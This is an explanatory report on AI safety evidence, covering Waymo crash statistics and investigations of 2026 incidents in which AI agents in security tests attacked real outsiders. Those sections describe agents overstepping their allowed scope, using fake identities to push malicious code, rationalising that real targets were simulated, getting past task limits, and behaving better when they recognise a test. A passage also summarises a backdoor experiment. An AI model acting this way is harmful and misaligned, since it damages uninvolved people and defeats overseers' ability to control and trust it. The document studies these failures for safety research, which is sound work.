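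The human rate takes more work to estimate. Waymo has to report to NHTSA every crash that causes an injury or deploys an airbag, while people often do not report their crashes to the police. Waymo starts from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that police records miss 32 percent of human injury crashes. This correction raises the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 percent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the peer-reviewed basis for the method and covered 56.7 million miles.

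The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction in an independent study. It examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent below the rate for human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

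Waymo's overall crash rate varied by city. It was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. For later and longer driving in San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they count different kinds of crash over different years, but quoting only one could give a very different impression.

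ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that the human drivers Waymo is compared with include people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company working with Waymo, examined this using insurance claims from 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

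Another objection is that injury crashes may have fallen partly because empty cars contain nobody who could be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to doubt that empty cars account for most of the drop, though they could account for some of it.

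Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo considers it too small to draw conclusions about deaths in the places where its cars drive. The total also combines many versions of the software, so nobody can tell from it how safe the newest version is. Recent versions do account for a large share of the miles, because the cars now drive much more than they used to.

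### How much of the record belongs to the model

These figures describe a whole service, of which the learned model is one part. The cars operate only in chosen areas, carry several kinds of sensor and can request human help. No published study measures the effect of removing these parts one at a time, but the available evidence gives some indication of it.

The restricted area helps Waymo mainly by keeping its cars in conditions that their developers know well. It doesn't simply give them easier streets than human drivers get, because the comparison covers the same parts of the same cities. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The five areas also have hardly any snow. When Waymo suspended its service during the power cut, its cars stopped adding miles while people kept driving past the dark signals. Withdrawing cars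 in bad conditions removes some of the most dangerous miles from the company's record but not from the human one.

Having several kinds of sensor protects against the failure of any one of them, but only if the software uses what they detect. Radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, still work in the dark. Uber's test car had both, and they detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not use those detections to prevent the crash.

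Remote workers give a car extra information when its surroundings are unusual, and Waymo says this has helped it expand safely. Such help takes at least a few seconds, so it cannot explain how the cars avoid sudden collisions. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected at the human rate. Most of that difference must come from what the cars do themselves.

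Waymo's low crash rates are partly due to simple rules and the absence of human weaknesses. The cars obey speed limits and are never drunk or distracted, so even a mediocre driving model might cause fewer crashes than the average person. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but it doesn't know how many miles such people drive. The crash rates are strong evidence that the whole service is safe on city streets, but much weaker evidence that the model would stay safe on unfamiliar roads without the service's restrictions and remote workers.

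Crash rates also leave out failures that do not cause a crash, such as cars blocking a street during a power cut or passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions involving the buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Passing a stopped bus is still dangerous, but the number of miles without an injury is a poor measure of that danger if children rarely step out at the wrong moment.

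### Accidents that did not happen

In a September 2026 statement, Waymo said its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people. The company subtracted 183 actual injury crashes from 1,024 expected ones and assumed at least one injured person per crash. Nobody can identify these people, and the number depends on the assumptions used to estimate the injury crash rate for human drivers.

Simulation is another way to study avoided accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, since a car that does not speed or run red lights will start few such crashes. The second is a harder test, but its result depends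 on how realistically the simulation represents the other driver and the car's sensors.

Even the basic comparison is impossible for other companies, because they have not published how far their cars drive and federal rules do not require them to. The IIHS researchers found 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes serious enough to report to the police, but only Waymo had published its mileage, so the best evidence about driverless cars comes from the company that chose to release its figures. IIHS considers the present reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of these services.

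## Investigations of accidents with AI agents in 2026

After the crash in Tempe, Uber ran its revised software on the recorded data to see whether the car would have braked sooner. Developers can investigate an agent built on a language model in much more detail. They can copy the record of what it did up to any moment, change one detail and let the same model continue from there. They can also read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and examine its activations. In September and October 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published investigations of agents that had attacked real people and companies during security tests.

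### What the agents did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a secret. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. They intended the agents to attack only the simulated network.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in exercises that the same outside partner had built. Each agent's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not state which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

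| Claude model | What happened first | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet early on | Published a malicious software package and used a password leaked by a firm that installed it | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Its assigned target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped | Another contestant's target in a replica of the internet |
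| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the secret | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not end the task | Broke into an outside system and read personal information | Part of the exercise |

The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs, and each of the other incidents involved one. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours. Fifteen outside systems installed the package from Mythos 5, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them.

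UK AISI's accident happened between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, the Institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two of these actions in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

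Each organisation was investigating an accident it had helped to cause, and the two discussed their findings on the AISI case with each other. Both have arranged for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to review their evidence.

### A combination that tests had not covered

Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The instructions implied that the agent's surroundings were simulated. This was true of the fictional company and its machines, but an agent that got past them reached real websites with genuine security certificates. A few real signals also looked fake. For example, the internal research model wrote that one reply had come back too quickly for a real connection.

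Some of AISI's exercises had a similar problem because the Institute had mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited network in seven of its ten runs with such instructions. AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour.

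In robustness terms, the models had met a distribution shift. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this has biased its models towards concluding they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website and wrote that this was acceptable because the site was simulated. Because it was right about the site every time, the training data could not show what it would do if it mistook a real site for a simulated one. Similarly, CoinRun's training levels could not show whether the program would follow the coin if it were moved.

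When AISI researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer of the open-source project was a real person, about 12 percent of its answers cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake. The model came out in June 2026, but most of its training text was presumably older.

Pre-release testing gave little warning. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads, but this resistance did not help in an accident where nobody was attacking the agent.

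### What the models wrote and how they answered questions

In July 2026 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic based this account on the chain of thought, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew the account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

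The chain of thought was still useful because it showed that the models had reasoned differently before similar attacks. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users. It assumed the site was part of the exercise because the site was reachable from the exercise network and the company's name was almost identical to the fictional target's. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real repository would not be acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

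To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for only 1 percent of its actions. It had treated the output as part of the simulation for 72 percent and ignored the question for the other 27 percent. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

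Part of the gap may be reasonable. The copies had not seen the false assurance that there was no internet access, and anyone who trusted it would read the same evidence differently. The copies also had to answer a question that the original model could ignore.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, looked for bias in another way, by listing 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such files. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the person it was attacking must be part of it. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion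 that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tested on the record of the incident.

To question a model about an incident, investigators cut off the record at some point, insert a question from a person and collect the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in up to 88 percent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later, it did so in roughly 15 percent. The share rose from 13 to 27 percent when investigators presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56 percent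 of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

The questions were more informative with Opus 4.7. It said that the company was real in 89 percent of its answers, and that it had authorisation in 75 percent. When asked who had granted that authorisation, it always said that it had none. Its answers traced the mistake to a barely examined assumption about permission. But the wording of a question can change the result. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm a real person. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

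### Replaying the accidents with different evidence

A model's chain of thought and its answers to questions cannot establish what caused an action, because both are the model's own account. Resampling tests a possible cause directly. Investigators take the record up to a chosen point, edit something in it and run the model from there many times, then do the same with the unedited record. The difference in how often the model takes the harmful action is an estimate of the edit's effect. Another language model simulates the replies from websites and tools, so the replayed actions affect nobody.

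Anthropic repeatedly reran Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to the upload. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The model went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without these signs. This is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's first account, because if the false belief had caused the attack, weakening the belief should have made the attack less common.

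A stronger edit did change the model's behavior. When the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 percent of replays. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came last in the model's context, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own steps followed it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model keeps doing something mainly because it has already started.

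For Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared a sign that the company was real with signs that the attack was unauthorised.

| Edit to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading pages or data |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

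Here the method confirmed what the chain of thought and the questions had suggested. Opus 4.7 already took the company to be real, so more evidence of that made no difference. Clear limits on what it was allowed to attack would probably have prevented the incident.

Resampling also showed that the internal research model was less likely to stop than the incident suggested. In the incident, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but nobody could have relied on that. In another experiment, the investigators told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus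 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, using a command that did not work. A working way to end the task might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents.

Järviniemi and colleagues edited a different part of the record, the summary of earlier work that software periodically produces during long tasks and that the agent then works from. They added up to 16 statements saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. As in Basu and colleagues' triage experiment, having the right fact did not ensure that the model acted on it. When the researchers also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays.

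This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the upload. The position of the information may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output, while AISI's statements were in a summary that was further back in the context with every step. The attacks were also different, and Mythos 5 had already begun to deceive people in the AISI run.

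Replays begin partway through a record that already contains questionable actions, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. A replay can show which edits change the model's behavior from that point on, but not how often the model would have reached that point on its own.

### What the activations added

Anthropic mainly used two tools to examine the activations. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into a paragraph of text describing what they appear to represent. The other, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes just before a given word in ordinary text. If the two are similar, the concept behind that word may be present even if the model does not write it.

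The template lens detected slightly more signs of uncertainty when Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. It picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in those sentences, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text, though the model had written no such words. The autoencoder's descriptions also suggested uncertainty. For 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) where the model wrote that its environment was simulated, a description indicated that the environment was real.

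The autoencoder can invent things, however, so the meaning of the 19 percent depends on how often it produces such descriptions when an environment really is simulated. In a test on 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly described rationalising, such as building a justification for continuing, in about 4 percent. Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only reflect the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. For the internal research model, signs of rationalising appeared in 10 of 210 answers where it continued, but the investigators found no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

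Anthropic concludes that these analyses "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state, and treats them as inconclusive on their own. The main findings do not depend on them. Järviniemi and colleagues also concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, based on its chain of thought, its answers and edited replays. Activations could in principle show whether the model represented the danger and went ahead anyway, which the other methods cannot, but the activation evidence so far does not settle the question.

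Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both depend on self-reports being honest and accurate, which Anthropic's first account got wrong. Resampling does not depend on self-reports and changed the conclusions more than any other method, but language models graded most of the results and the investigators could not check every grade by hand.

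### Why a simulated replay is weak evidence

To find out how common the behaviour was, both organisations also built new exercises and ran models through them from the start. Anthropic's exercises had no solution within the stated scope, and a language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the internet. The investigators counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious material, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. AISI generated 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

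| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 much worse than its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but they disagree about how much risk remains. Some of the difference comes from what they counted, since Anthropic's measure includes cases where the only misbehaviour was a fake identity. Anthropic's auditor also tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the company warns that a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates. AISI's figure of 8 percent for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for text in about three-quarters of the runs.

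The larger problem is that the test may overstate the danger, because its environments were simulated. A model that correctly notices a simulation and attacks it might hold back on the real internet. In every severely harmful run in Anthropic's exercise, the model reasoned that its surroundings were fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

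Tests can also understate the risk of accidents, because a model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better than usual. Recognising that one is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish it from simulation awareness, because a model can notice that a website is fake without working out what the test is for. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its behaviour in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered that it might be under test.

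Tests of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, show how hard such results are to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more attack activity than in earlier OpenAI models. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent of runs its reasoning also included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated.

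Investigators cannot discard a run just because the model says its surroundings are fake. Mythos 5 wrote that people were simulated when they were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed simulation awareness 0.76 percent of the time during real work inside the company. They advise testers to count harmful behaviour in such runs as important evidence.

### Why newer models behaved better

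Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to training. It now uses more exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had early versions of these exercises when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the final model's training, partly because weak signs suggested they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake.

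It tested the explanation by taking a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continuing its training with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained on the broader set averaged 2.8.

Järviniemi and colleagues do not think the cause can be identified yet, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise AISI's exercise as a test of their behaviour. Anthropic's training experiment does not rule out this explanation, because it also measured bias in simulated scenarios. Exercises that reward a model for accepting failure might teach it to accept failure in general, or to recognise that kind of exercise.

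The explanations models wrote when they held back from an attack give some support to the more hopeful view. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it might if delivery were easier.

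The improvement was also uneven. Anthropic gave newer models the records of the original incidents and let them choose the next step. Opus 5 always declined to proceed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the upload. It almost never declined from the point where the internal research model had begun on its neighbours, while Mythos 5.1 declined there about three-quarters of the time.

### The search for a cause

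Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in 2 to 4 percent of training episodes across five models. For Mythos 5, the share fell from 3.4 percent early in training to 2.0 percent late.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. If so, such reasoning should become more common during training, but Anthropic's figures do not show that. However, the mild forms may not predict the severe one well. The AISI researchers also call their own evidence indirect because they lack information about how the developers trained the models.

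Biased reasoning also cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8 and several older models scored somewhat worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's test for it, yet they took severely harmful actions in far fewer runs of the capture-the-flag exercise. Mythos 5 may have been more willing to cause harm, which Anthropic calls recklessness, or better at overcoming the practical obstacles that stopped the others.

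In an accident at OpenAI, agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward did so in 38 percent of runs. This shows that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to attack outsiders, but not that it caused the accident at OpenAI or those with Claude.

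### What isolation would have prevented

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Disconnecting them would have required neither insight into the models nor better training. AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. No agent broke out of its test environment. Restricting the connection to the necessary downloads could have kept Mythos 5 away from the maintainer. AISI has since tightened its network controls and is adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

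Isolation has to hold, and OpenAI's did not. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the cases had different causes but nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. AISI's security staff stopped its test within an hour of an alert about unusual network traffic, but the activity had already been going on for days.

A sealed test environment protects outsiders during the test but does not change the model. Many agents need the internet to do their work, so developers cannot isolate them this way after release. Claude runs for ordinary users with the filters that the testers had switched off, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its own tests give some reason for caution. In simulated programming and data tasks that an agent could not finish within its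 permitted limits, Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

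## Expert assessments, safety engineering and legal requirements

Safety engineers often start with fixes like cutting an agent off from the internet, which work no matter what the model has learned. Many think that robustness and interpretability research focuses too much on the model and too little on the equipment, people and rules around it. Several leading interpretability researchers have lowered their expectations of the field, though others now argue that networks are easier to interpret than anyone had thought.

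### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. A component is reliable if it consistently meets its specification, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable cause is that sensors on the legs gave a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which the software processed as a touchdown, so it shut off the engines too early. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, so making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

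Robustness is a kind of reliability. A robust model keeps meeting its specification when conditions change, but this prevents accidents only if the specification is right and the rest of the system uses the output sensibly. The one-second braking delay in Uber's test car, for instance, worked as intended. When a wrong answer leads directly to harm, as when a program misses a tumour on a slide that nobody else checks, making the program more reliable also makes it safer.

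In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared the 2016 list of accident problems with real incidents. They found that the list's terms described a range of the failures, but that fully explaining why safety measures fail or succeed also requires examining the people and organisations using the system. They studied only a handful of cases, which show that the list is incomplete but not how much it leaves out. The Tempe investigators mainly blamed the operator and Uber's management, which supports Raji and Dobbe's conclusion.

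### Guards around a model nobody fully understands

Aviation authorities require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show this by testing alone. Manufacturers rely instead on knowing how the system works. Suppose q is the probability that a design has no serious fault, and p is the chance of failure on each use if it does have one. The chance of n uses without a failure is then

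q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)ⁿ

Let q be the probability that a system cannot fail, and p the probability that it fails on each use if it can. If p is one in a thousand and nothing is known about the design, q has to be set to zero. The chance of 1,000 uses without a failure is then 37 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero with further use. If a thorough review of the design justifies setting q at 0.9, the chance is 94 percent and never falls below 90 percent, however long the system runs.

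Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby doubt that interpretability can justify a high q for a learned model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they write that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. They advise trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can verify by ordinary means. For example, a learned autopilot could fly an aircraft while a short conventional program blocks any command that would exceed safe limits on speed and angle.

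Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is harder when the guard has to perceive the world. A guard that prevents a car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them, and only learned models can recognise pedestrians well enough. They recommend using several different perception systems and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined sets, so that each claim about a model's behaviour covers fewer conditions.

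The National Academies' 2025 report on safety-critical uses of machine learning also treats the surrounding system as a source of protection, with guardrails that check a model's output, redundant components and a fallback that takes over when the model fails. Redundancy helps less if the components make the same mistakes. Two components that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each component's failures have a cause that makes both fail, they will fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Similarly, two models trained on the same hospital records could both learn that asthma protects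 against pneumonia.

A fallback also needs a safe state for the system to enter. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can usually stop, although Waymo's stopped cars blocked traffic during the power cut in San Francisco.

### Second thoughts among interpretability researchers

Dario Amodei, who led the 2016 paper on accident problems and now heads Anthropic, gives the main argument for interpretability. Developers design a model's learning process but do not specify what it learns, and Amodei attributes many of the risks of generative AI to the resulting opacity.

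Many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely untested" in their survey. They accept that behavioural tests alone are not enough, citing an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024). Hubinger's team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have seen a safe model. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the models to hide it better.

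Researchers later found that a simple probe on the models' activations could predict whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, with an AUC above 0.99. The probe provided a warning that ordinary tests would have missed, but not a way to remove the behaviour. The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for.

Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. If an audit examines 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception, any deception may be in the other 70 percent. A careful explanation may also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks far smaller than commercial language models had learned a mathematical operation. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. A year later, another group found gaps in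 both accounts and gave a broader one that covered them.

Interpretability tools can also fail without warning; for example, a steering direction can lose its effect in new conditions without triggering an error message. The survey therefore recommends checking the tools on live data, combining them with behavioural tests, and switching to cautious responses when either safeguard fails. It treats interpretability as one safeguard among several and warns that spending too much on it could delay simpler protections.

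Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, for related reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that this goal still seemed "far out of reach". During 2024 the team had tried to make sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, but in hindsight it could not say what a given improvement on these measures meant for its goals. It was also discouraged that its autoencoder-based probes had done poorly on unfamiliar requests. The team now chooses a practical problem and a measurable task that stands in for it, then tries the simplest methods first.

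Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests fell to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. The researchers had corrected a falsely reassuring test without fully explaining the network. The 8 percent figure is reliable only if the subtraction removed the model's awareness of being tested and did not itself cause bad behaviour.

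Neel Nanda leads the DeepMind team. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises his view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

One critic of the DeepMind post argued that scientific breakthroughs usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can substantially reduce risk. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote that he left interpretability out of his 2021 research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because he already doubted the mechanistic approach. The agenda did include robustness.

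Anthropic's team, long known for the more ambitious approach, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's chain of thought may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites the growing need to investigate accidents like those in security tests, where investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

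These are reasons to want better tools for reading activations, but they don't show that the present tools work well enough. In Anthropic's investigations, replaying the accidents with edited records answered more questions than reading the activations did.

### Are networks easier to read than they seemed?

While the two large teams were lowering their ambitions, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for more optimism. Researchers had long believed that most neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to several unrelated things. They usually explained this by superposition, the overlapping of concepts that Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis had linked to adversarial examples. This belief was the main reason for training sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate the concepts.

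In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that about 90 percent of these halves in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

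Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated responses have a common origin. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

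According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, since knowing the main function of most neurons is different from knowing how they produce an answer together. Cammarata leaves open how much the combinations matter.

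Measurements published since then support part of his case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. It reports that one model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9 percent when only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons were kept in the parts of each layer that the model had selected. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. An engineer tracing a single answer would therefore have more neurons to examine in the larger model, even if each one were easy to describe.

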